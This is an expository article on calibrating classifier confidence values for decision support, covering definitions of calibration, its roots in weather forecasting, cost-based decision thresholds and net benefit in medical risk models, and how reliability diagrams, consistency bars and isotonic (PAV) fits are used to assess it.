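# Calibration of classifier confidence for decision support: the case for it, how it is measured and how it is improved

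## What a confidence value is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis for chest scans. Most classifiers also give each label a confidence value, a number between 0 and 1, which people who use them to support decisions tend to read as the probability that the label is right. This reading is correct if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it is about a century old. It is more complicated in machine learning because a classifier may have hundreds of classes, while a rain forecast has two.

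### From an input to a confidence value

A neural network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one real number per class, called a logit. A larger logit favours its class more, but logits can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, it gives

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

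Suppose the logits for a chest scan are 2 for healthy, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for tuberculosis. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, here "healthy". In the usual set-up, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes, the confidence value is that largest probability, 0.67. With two classes, a single probability f is enough, because the other class gets 1 − f. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines confidence in this case as the larger of f and 1 − f, which is never below 0.5.

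This arithmetic does not by itself make 0.67 the probability that the scan is healthy. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87, and both sets of outputs are positive and sum to 1. Only cases with known diagnoses can show which confidence, if either, matches the share of such scans that turn out healthy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) makes the same point about a quite different task, where a low calibration error, rather than the softmax, justifies reading the outputs as probabilities.

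### The definition

Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration in a form equivalent to

P(label correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The vertical bar means "given that". Among all the inputs that receive confidence p, the share whose predicted label is correct must be p. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. If fewer are right, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if more are right it is underconfident. The probability is taken over the whole population of inputs and their true labels, so calibration depends on both the classifier and the population.

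Calibration can only be usefully judged over many predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single predicted probability of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. If seven of ten such predictions come true, the match is perfect. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a passage in which the UK Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts to the public in the same way. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and your garden stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, because it has to be judged over "a long run of days".

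A calibrated probability need not be *the* probability of the case at hand. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated predictor can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% while another calibrated predictor puts it at 30%. Both can be calibrated because each figure is the frequency of rain on the days when that predictor gives that figure, and the two sets of days are different.

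### An idea from weather forecasting

Meteorologists compared stated probabilities with outcomes long before classifiers existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, which groups 123 rain forecasts into ten probability bands and shows how many in each band were followed by rain. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, and after seven of the 31 between 20% and 29%.

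Brier (1950) made the same comparison for a series of 85 forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper now better known for the score it introduced. Brier found that the stated and observed figures were related, but that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale. By 1977, Murphy and Winkler could report in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American weather forecasters state their probabilities "in a reliable manner". Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated.

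*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the definition that later writers quote: events given a probability of 30% by a well-calibrated forecaster occur 30% of the time in the long run. The paper is mostly about how forecasters must view their own record. It considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, obeys the laws of probability, and learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain (with subjective probability one) that the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days will converge over any infinite series of days selected using only what the forecaster knows the day before.

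Dawid saw this theorem as a problem for the theory of rational belief, because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated and a sensible one would admit that they might not be. Forecasters who are consistent in this sense expect to be calibrated whether or not they are, so their confidence in their own forecasts is no evidence of calibration. People who use the forecasts therefore have to check them against outcomes.

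### Calibrated and still useless

Both Brier and Dawid saw that calibration is not enough. In a place where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who looks at nothing and announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who studies the charts says 90% on 20 of those days, of which 18 are wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts are more useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not.

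*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes a classifier for a problem with two equally common classes. It returns a confidence of 0.5 for every input and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. More generally, a classifier that always outputs the base rates (the overall frequencies of the classes) is calibrated for any problem.

Many different classifiers can be calibrated for the same problem. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that a classifier is calibrated if it sorts inputs into groups by any rule and reports, for each input, the class frequencies in its group. A single group for all inputs gives the base-rate predictor, while a separate group for each distinct input gives the ideal classifier, which outputs the true probabilities for that input. Calibration alone cannot distinguish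 between these two classifiers and the many in between. Vaicenavicius and colleagues find it encouraging that there are so many calibrated classifiers, since the ideal one is almost impossible to find.

The rungs differ in discrimination, which is how well the scores separate cases of different classes, whatever their numerical values. A forecaster who said 51% before every wet day and 49% before every dry one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. That fault is easy to repair once somebody notices it, because a user can read 51% as "certain" and 49% as "impossible". Reinterpreting the numbers can't help a forecaster who says 30% every day, because the forecast is the same for wet days and dry ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution, which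 is the power of different forecasts to separate cases with different outcomes.

Brier advised looking at how often a forecaster uses each probability, as well as how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies. Forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful, provided that they match the frequencies.

### More than two classes

Machine learning researchers were already recalibrating classifiers around 2000, but the subject stayed fairly small until Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the day were poorly calibrated. Lane counts 82 major measures of calibration, with about ten new ones a year since that paper. The number of definitions grew too. A rain forecast is one number, but a classifier with three classes outputs three, and calibration can be required of the largest, of each separately, or of all three jointly.

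| Kind of calibration | Group together the cases that share… | What must hold in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | the same confidence value | the share of correct labels equals the confidence |
| Class-wise | the same probability for one given class | the share of that class equals that probability (and so for each class) |
| Full | the same vector of class probabilities | the share of every class equals its entry in the vector |

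Top-label calibration, the condition that Guo and colleagues defined, is the most common form, according to Lane. It has several names. Guo and colleagues called it "perfect calibration", and Silva Filho and colleagues call it "confidence calibration". In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) complain of a "perplexing variety of names" for the whole family of calibration conditions.

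Resin and colleagues also give about the simplest example of what top-label calibration lets through. In terms of the chest scans, suppose a classifier produces the same output for each of 100 patients:

| | Healthy | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Patients out of 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The classifier labels every patient "healthy" with confidence 0.4, and it is right for 40 patients in 100. Top-label calibration holds exactly, so someone who checked only the confidence values would find nothing wrong. Full calibration fails, because pneumonia is far more common than the classifier predicts and tuberculosis is far less common. The label is also a poor choice, since pneumonia is the most common condition in the group.

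Checking class-wise calibration would reveal this error but can miss others. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class classifier with six equally frequent outputs that is calibrated top-label and class-wise but not fully calibrated. Two of its outputs give class 1 a probability of 10%. Class 1 occurs 20% of the time after one of them and never after the other, so the errors cancel and the average is 10%, as stated.

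Class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration. In a footnote, Silva Filho and colleagues give a 40-case example in which every class is calibrated when considered separately, yet only seven of the 20 labels given with confidence 0.4 are correct, or 35%.

Errors in confidence can also cancel out between labels. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine two equally large groups of patients. The classifier diagnoses one group with disease 1 and the other with disease 2, each time with confidence 0.6. Of the patients diagnosed with disease 1, 20% have it, and all of those diagnosed with disease 2 have it. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are correct, which matches the confidence. But a patient wants to know how likely they are to have the disease they were diagnosed with, and 0.6 is badly wrong for both groups.

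Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this in a real network, ResNet-50, tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. They propose requiring calibration separately for each predicted label. Confusingly, they reserve the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter requirement.

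Not everyone insists on full calibration, because checking it takes too much data. One needs many cases with nearly the same vector of probabilities, and the number of possible vectors grows very quickly with the number of classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that even distinguishing a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from fully calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes. Lane adds that some classifiers report a probability only for the most likely class, so only their top-label calibration can be checked.

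The loss matters most when an unlikely class is dangerous. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two outputs for a self-driving car's camera. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". A check of confidence values does not distinguish between them.

With only two classes, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent, but top-label calibration is still weaker. Suppose a filter gives half of all emails a 0.8 probability of being spam, and 90% of these are spam. It gives the other half a probability of 0.2, and 30% of these are spam. Its confidence is always 0.8, in "spam" for the first half and in "not spam" for the second. These labels are right 90% and 70% of the time, which averages to 80%, so top-label calibration holds even though both stated probabilities of spam are wrong. Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and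 colleagues state that the distinctions disappear with two classes, but Resin and colleagues correctly disagree.

### A running example

The measures of calibration are easiest to follow on numbers small enough to check by hand. Take a two-class classifier that has made 1,000 predictions, 200 at each of five confidence values:

| Confidence value | Predictions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 |
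| 0.65 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 170 |

The table records only confidence and correctness, so it bears on top-label calibration alone. This classifier is overconfident.

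## Why decision makers would want calibrated confidence

The classifier in the running example is overconfident, but whether this does harm depends on how people use its confidence values. Someone who always accepts the predicted label loses nothing, because better confidence values would leave the labels unchanged. The case for calibration concerns users who choose between actions and need to know how probable an outcome must be before they act on it.

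### The threshold comes from the costs

Gopalan and Hu take the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1, in whatever unit the owner likes, and leaving it at home on a wet day costs 0.9. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss from carrying it is 0.1 × (1 − p), and the expected loss from leaving it is 0.9 × p. Carrying is better when

0.1 × (1 − p) < 0.9 × p, which simplifies to p > 0.1

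This 0.1 is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. With two possible actions and two kinds of error, it equals the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act when needed. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

A label alone would not help the owner decide. When the chance of rain is 30%, the most likely outcome is "dry", but the owner should still take the umbrella.

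### Taking the numbers at face value

The derivation treats p as the true probability of rain, but a user has only a forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove that the user should apply the same threshold to the forecast if the forecaster is calibrated.

Their theorem covers any decision with two possible outcomes, whatever the available actions and payoffs. An action is the best response to a stated probability if it would have the highest expected payoff were that probability true. The theorem is that if a predictor is calibrated, always choosing the best response has at least as high an expected payoff as any other way of turning its stated probabilities into actions. Conversely, if always choosing the best response is optimal for every such decision, the predictor must be calibrated.

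To prove the first half, take all the days with a forecast of 15%. A user who has only the forecast cannot tell these days apart, so the most they can do is pick the action that works best for the whole group. Because the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 15% of these days, so that action is the best response to a 15% chance of rain. The same argument applies to every other forecast.

To show the converse, Gopalan and Hu use a decision maker who names a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 1 minus the squared distance between that number and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A decision maker who trusts the forecast does best to repeat it. But the number with the highest average payoff is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, and repeating the forecast lowers the average payoff by the square of the gap between the two. So a miscalibrated predictor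 always misleads at least one possible user.

The theorem compares different uses of the same forecasts, while the benefit of a better forecaster depends on the user's costs. In the earlier example, one forecaster always gives 30%, and the colleague gives 90% on 20 days in 100 and 15% on the other 80. The umbrella owner's threshold is 0.1, so the owner carries the umbrella every day with either forecaster and loses 7 units per 100 days. The colleague's extra skill doesn't help this owner. If the costs were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.2. The owner would still carry the umbrella every day with the constant forecast, losing 14 units, but would leave it at home on 80 days with the colleague's forecasts, losing 10.

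### What trusting an overconfident classifier costs

In the running example, suppose a wrong label costs 10, and a human review costs 2 and always gives the right label. Accepting a label that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of a review when p is above 0.8. The actual costs for each group of 200 predictions are as follows.

| Confidence value | Correct labels | Cost of accepting all 200 | Cost of reviewing all 200 |
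|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 110 | 900 | 400 |
| 0.65 | 120 | 800 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 170 | 300 | 400 |

A user who trusts the confidence values accepts the labels at 0.85 and 0.95 and sends the rest to review. This user expects 40 errors among the accepted labels and a total cost of 1,600, but there are 80 errors and the total is 2,000. The best rule is to review the 0.85 group as well, since only 75% of its labels are right, which brings the total down to 1,900.

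Reviewing all 1,000 cases would also cost 2,000. So this user gains nothing from the classifier's confidence, although it contains enough information to save 100.

The theorem applies here with "the label is right" and "the label is wrong" as the two outcomes, so top-label calibration is enough for this user. That is true only because every wrong label is equally bad. If calling a patient healthy is much worse when the patient has tuberculosis than when they have pneumonia, the user can't decide from the confidence in "healthy" alone and needs calibrated probabilities for each disease.

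### Referring the doubtful cases

Passing a case on instead of labelling it is called the reject option. C. K. Chow, who studied it for character-recognition machines in the 1950s, showed that the best rule is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the costs. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs r, the threshold is 1 − r. In the running example a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the threshold is again 0.8. Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, so a user who applies it to a classifier's confidence values is relying on those values being calibrated.

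Some referral schemes don't rely on calibrated confidence. If a review team has time for 600 cases out of 1,000, it should take the 600 with the lowest confidence, and any other scores that ranked the cases in the same order would select the same 600. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, describe an equivalent case in which a health service's budget covers a fixed number of treatments. They set each risk model's cutoff to select that number of patients, so the calibration of the models' probabilities doesn't affect the comparison.

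A recent example comes from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, who tested a model that chooses among listed answers to questions about medical images. Over all 36,286 test cases it was right 62.33% of the time. On the most confident 14.4% of cases it was right 92.67% of the time, and they suggest referring the rest to a clinician. That would be a lot of referrals, about 31,000, and the model's accuracy on them works out at roughly 57%. (Some 92% of the test cases are questions about figures in biomedical papers, so the percentages tell us little about a clinic.)

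These accuracy figures are evidence that the model ranks cases well. Squaring every confidence value would ruin its calibration but leave both percentages unchanged. Calibration matters for deciding whether 14.4% is the right share to accept. That decision depends on the accuracy of the cases right at the cutoff, which a calibrated confidence value gives, rather than on the average accuracy of all accepted cases. In the running example, the 400 labels with confidence 0.85 or more are right 80% of the time on average, which just meets a threshold of 0.8, but half of them are right only 75% of the time and should go to review.

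### Treating patients by estimated risk

Doctors who decide whether to treat someone based on an estimated risk need that estimate to be well calibrated. But systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, an overview for medical researchers, found that researchers studying prediction models check calibration far less often than discrimination.

A medical risk model gives the probability of one event, such as a heart attack within ten years, and the doctor treats patients whose risk exceeds a threshold. It is hard to put a price on a missed cancer, so medical statisticians work backwards and read the costs off the threshold. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 20% but no lower is in effect accepting four needless treatments for each useful one. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, imagine a clinician putting it as "I would not do more than five biopsies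 to find one cancer". The measure called net benefit uses these odds to weigh false positives (patients treated needlessly) against true positives (patients treated who needed it). For a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody has a positive net benefit if the threshold is below the event rate (the share of patients who have the event) and a negative one if the threshold is above it. A decision curve plots the net benefit of a model against the threshold, next to the curves for these two default policies. Using the model is worse than having no model at any threshold where its curve falls below either of the other two.

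Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rearranges the formula into two conditions. At threshold t, a model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment exceeds t. It beats treating everybody exactly when the event rate among the remaining patients is below t. A calibrated model cannot do worse than either policy in expectation, because its stated risks match the event rates, and those risks are at least t for the patients it selects and below t for the rest.

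When a model overestimates risk, clinics treat people whose real risk is below the treatment threshold. Suppose a model selects 100 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 20%, and only 15 of them have the disease. At that threshold, a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive, so the 85 false positives outweigh the 15 true positives by 21.25 to 15. The net benefit is negative, and treating nobody would be better. Underestimated risks leave people untreated whose real risk is above the threshold, and if there are enough of them, treating everybody is better than using the model.

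In simulations with 500,000 patients each, Van Calster and Vickers found that miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Overestimating risk made some models worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimating it made some worse than treating everybody at thresholds below that rate. Models whose risk estimates were too extreme could fail in both ways. Models whose estimates were too close to the event rate lost some net benefit but never did worse than either default policy, so this seems to be the safer error. Miscalibration reduced net benefit less in models with better discrimination.

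They also found the pattern in published studies. A version of the Framingham score adapted for Britain overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in a large group of British patients. In that group, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease. At thresholds of about 20% and higher, using the score to decide treatment was worse than treating nobody. This matters because Rapsomaniki and colleagues give 20% as the British threshold for prescribing statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at the time. Two models for prostate cancer also failed on the same group of men, one by underestimating low risks and the other by overestimating high ones.

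### When is miscalibration harmful?

Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is below that of treating everybody or of treating nobody. Kathleen Kerr and colleagues object that this definition is too narrow. They constructed a miscalibrated model that beats both default policies but would do substantially better if it were recalibrated, and they count that shortfall as harm too. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, including Kerr, restate the objection in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021).

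Their own data appear to include a real case. American guidelines from 2013 recommend statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%, a threshold which implies that the benefit of treating a future case is about 12 times the harm of treating someone needlessly. Among 538 Black men in a long-running American study, the official risk calculator predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but 7.1% of the men had an event. Mishra and colleagues divide net benefit by the event rate, so that a perfect model scores 1, treating nobody scores 0 and, in this group, treating everybody scores slightly below 0. The calculator scored 0.175, and they estimate that the same ranking of patients could score 0.362 if the predicted risks were accurate at the threshold. The calculator did no harm by Van Calster and Vickers' definition, but it delivered about half of the benefit it could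 have. The estimates are rough because the sample is so small, and the 95% confidence interval for the calculator's score runs from −0.082 to 0.432.

The two sides agree on the facts, and much of their dispute is about how to define one word. Van Calster and Vickers' comparison suits a clinic that must use a model as it stands or not at all, while Kerr's suits somebody who could still fix the model. The narrow definition is risky in practice, however, because a team that finds its model above both default curves may stop looking for ways to improve it.

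### Does only the threshold matter?

Mishra and colleagues also prove a result that seems to undercut the case for calibration in general. If a risk score ranks patients correctly, then among all the rescalings that keep their order, net benefit at a given threshold is highest exactly when the rescaled score is calibrated at that threshold. Errors elsewhere are harmless as long as they don't move any patient across the threshold. For example, if the threshold for prescribing statins is below 40%, a patient whose risk is 40% gets them whether the calculator gives 40% or 60%.

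They apply this in recalibration methods that give up some accuracy far from the threshold to gain more near it. In one simulation with 5,000 patients, this raised the score on their 0-to-1 scale from 0.455 to 0.504.

The objection is sound for one user with one threshold, so the user in the running example hardly needs calibration either. With enough labelled cases and fixed costs, this user could try different cutoffs, find that accepting only labels with confidence above 0.9 costs 1,900, and leave the confidence values as they are.

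A single threshold usually doesn't suit every user of a prediction. People consult the same rain forecast about umbrellas, garden parties and sprinklers. Decision curves exist because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against needless treatment. Van Calster and Vickers describe a patient who wants to be very sure of not having cancer before forgoing further tests. This patient has a low threshold and is harmed if the stated risk is too low. A patient who dreads the treatment has a high threshold and is harmed if the stated risk is too high. Mishra and colleagues report that even though statins have a single official threshold, risks from 5% to 10% can affect American cardiologists' decisions.

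The running example shows how much can depend on the user. Keep the cost of an error at 10 and vary the cost of a review:

| Cost of one review | Accept labels above | Total cost when trusting the confidence | Total cost of the best rule | Cost of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| 2.2 | 0.78 | 2,120 | 2,060 | 2,200 |
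| 3 | 0.70 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 3,000 |

Accepting everything costs 3,100 in every row. When a review costs 3, overconfidence does no damage. When a review costs 2.2, trusting the classifier is better than either accepting everything or reviewing everything, but overconfidence still wastes 60, which is the kind of harm Kerr and colleagues have in mind. When a review costs 1, the user would be better off reviewing everything than trusting the classifier, so the classifier is harmful even by the narrow definition.

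A classifier's developer seldom knows which row a user is in, and the user may change rows when reviewers become cheaper. Calibration at every level of confidence protects all users, and no weaker condition does, by the converse of Gopalan and Hu's theorem. The calibration decision loss measures miscalibration by how badly the worst-placed user can fare with the predictor.

### What the argument takes for granted

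Gopalan and Hu's guarantee holds for users who base the decision "solely" on the stated probability. Suppose that a calibrated classifier gives a confidence of 0.85 to images from two scanners, and that its labels are right 95% of the time for the first scanner and 75% for the second. If the threshold is 0.8, someone who sees only the confidence should accept all these labels, but someone who also knows which scanner took each image should review those from the second. Hoessly similarly notes that net benefit can fall below that of a default policy within a subgroup even when the model is calibrated overall. People who use classifiers often know things that the classifier doesn't, so this condition fails more often than the other two.

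The costs also have to be known, at least roughly. Net benefit calculations assume that the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits, and Hoessly warns that they become arbitrary if it doesn't. Rapsomaniki and colleagues show how such a threshold can reverse a comparison between models. If a treatment works and costs almost nothing, everybody should have it. If a guideline still sets a high threshold, a model that overestimates risk will look better than a calibrated one because it gets more people treated. Real guidelines are vulnerable to this problem because the people who write them also consider factors other than costs and benefits, such as the alternative treatments available.

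Finally, the new cases have to resemble those used to check the calibration. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict which men have only benign tissue left in their lymph nodes after chemotherapy for testicular cancer, and so don't need surgery. They developed it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where the figure was 27%. In Indiana the predictions were too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15 the model did worse than classing every patient as benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than classing none of them as benign. Van Calster and Vickers removed both failures by adjusting the predictions to the Indiana data, but they tested the adjusted model on the same patients they had used to adjust it.

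## Reliability diagrams: seeing where confidence and accuracy part

A hospital that adopts a model built on patients from elsewhere can check it by collecting cases with known outcomes and comparing those outcomes with the model's predicted probabilities. The usual tool is the reliability diagram, which medical researchers call a calibration plot. It plots observed frequency against predicted probability.

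### Drawing one by hand

Guo and colleagues give a recipe for top-label calibration:

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, called bins, and put every prediction into the bin that contains its confidence value.
2. In each bin, work out the average confidence and the accuracy (the share of correct labels).
3. Plot accuracy against average confidence, one point per bin, and add the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

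The classifier is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it.

With ten bins, each of the five confidence values in the running example falls in its own bin, and the five bins below 0.5 are empty. The points are (0.55, 0.55), (0.65, 0.60), (0.75, 0.70), (0.85, 0.75) and (0.95, 0.85). The first point is on the diagonal, the next two are 0.05 below it, and the last two are 0.10 below it. So the overconfidence is worst among the predictions that people are most inclined to accept without review.

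Guo and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The results for LeNet, an older five-layer design, roughly follow the diagonal. The results for a 110-layer ResNet fall well below it, although the ResNet is more accurate.

Many reliability diagrams use bars instead of points, which makes the gaps easy to misread. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, show a bin from 0 to 0.1 with a bar of height 0.08. The average prediction in that bin is 0.02, so the gap is 0.06. Someone who compares the bar with the middle of the bin, at 0.05, sees a gap of only 0.03. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose predictions in the bin averaged 0.08 would have the same bar.

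### Choosing the bins

Researchers mostly use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but according to Kängsepp and colleagues they have never agreed on how many to use or where to put the boundaries. The main alternative to equal-width bins is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put all 900 into one bin, and each of the other points on the diagram is based on only a handful of cases. Ten equal-mass bins split the 900 into nine groups, which gives much more detail where most of the data are, but the remaining bin combines everything from 0.5 to 0.9.

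The diagram can also change for trivial reasons. If we use four equal-width bins for the running example, one boundary falls on 0.75, a value that 200 predictions share. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper boundary, while those of Kängsepp and colleagues include their lower one. Both conventions are reasonable, and they give different diagrams:

| Bin that receives the 0.75 predictions | Lower point (confidence, accuracy) | Upper point (confidence, accuracy) |
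|---|---|---|
| Lower | (0.65, 0.617) | (0.90, 0.800) |
| Upper | (0.60, 0.575) | (0.85, 0.767) |

The difference is harmless here, but it isn't always. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem, because repeated values still fall on the boundaries. Numerical summaries that use the same bins are also unstable.

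Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point based on five cases can look the same as one based on five thousand. If a bin holds five predictions with confidence 0.85 and three of them are right, the point is at 0.60, far below the diagonal. Yet a perfectly calibrated classifier would get three or fewer right about one time in six. Careful authors therefore put a histogram of the predictions under the diagram. The histogram also shows when a forecaster gives the same probability every time, such as a 30% chance of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of days, that forecaster's diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

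### How far from the diagonal is too far?

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier produces points off the diagonal, because the number of correct labels in a finite sample varies by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how much straying to expect. The method simulates a world in which the stated probabilities are true:

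1. Draw a new set of predictions at random from the real ones, with replacement.
2. For each, make up an outcome, so that a prediction with confidence 0.85 comes out right with probability 0.85.
3. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
4. Repeat many times and mark, for each bin, the range that contains (say) the middle 95% of the results.

In the running example, with 200 predictions at each value, the bars come out roughly as follows.

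| Confidence value | Accuracy | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

Only the top two points lie outside their bars. The gaps at 0.65 and 0.75 could each be due to chance. With a tenth of the data and the same accuracies, no point would fall outside its bar, and we would have no good reason to call any single confidence value wrong.

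The bars apply to one point at a time. If a calibrated classifier has five points with 95% bars, at least one point will fall outside its bar about 23% of the time. But several small gaps in the same direction can add up to strong evidence of miscalibration even if every point is inside its bar. In the running example, about 750 labels should be correct if the confidence values are right. Only 690 are, a shortfall that chance would almost never produce.

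The bars also assume that the cases are independent. In *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) studied wind forecasts, where each hour resembles the next. This dependence means that perfectly reliable forecasts can stray further from the diagonal than the ordinary bars indicate, so they built bars that account for it. They thought independence might be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no events, because the cases with any given forecast tend to be scattered through the record. That reasoning would not apply to a test set with ten scans from each patient.

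With very many cases, the bars become so narrow that even trivial gaps fall outside them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, raise the same problem with statistical tests of calibration such as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which they call outdated. A significant result may reflect only a tiny error if the study is huge, and people take a non-significant result in a small study as proof of good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot with confidence intervals, which shows the size and direction of the error.

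### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan address the instability of reliability diagrams by removing the need to choose bins. They assume that the event never becomes less likely as the stated probability rises, and they plot the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes with the smallest squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds this curve by going through the cases in order of confidence. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If the new average is lower than the value before it, the algorithm pools again.

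Here it is on six predictions, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

| Confidence value | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool 0.60 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool 0.90 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pool 0.80 with those two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last pooling is necessary because the cases at 0.90 and 0.95 average 0.5, which is lower than the 1 at 0.80. Two of the three labels are correct, so the pooled value is 0.67. No value is now lower than the one before it, so the algorithm stops.

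Each flat stretch acts as a bin, and its height is the share of correct labels in it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) therefore calls the result adaptive binning. Researchers have long used the same fit, called isotonic regression, to recalibrate classifiers, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that its use for drawing diagrams is recent.

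Dimitriadis and colleagues call their version the CORP diagram, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based". In the running example the accuracies already rise with confidence, so there is nothing to pool and the diagram is the original five points joined by straight lines. The diagram was more informative in Niamey, where one of the forecasts tested came from a leading European weather centre that runs 52 simulations and reports the share that produce rain. For every forecast from 40% to 81% (21 to 42 of the 52 simulations), the fitted probability of rain was 48%.

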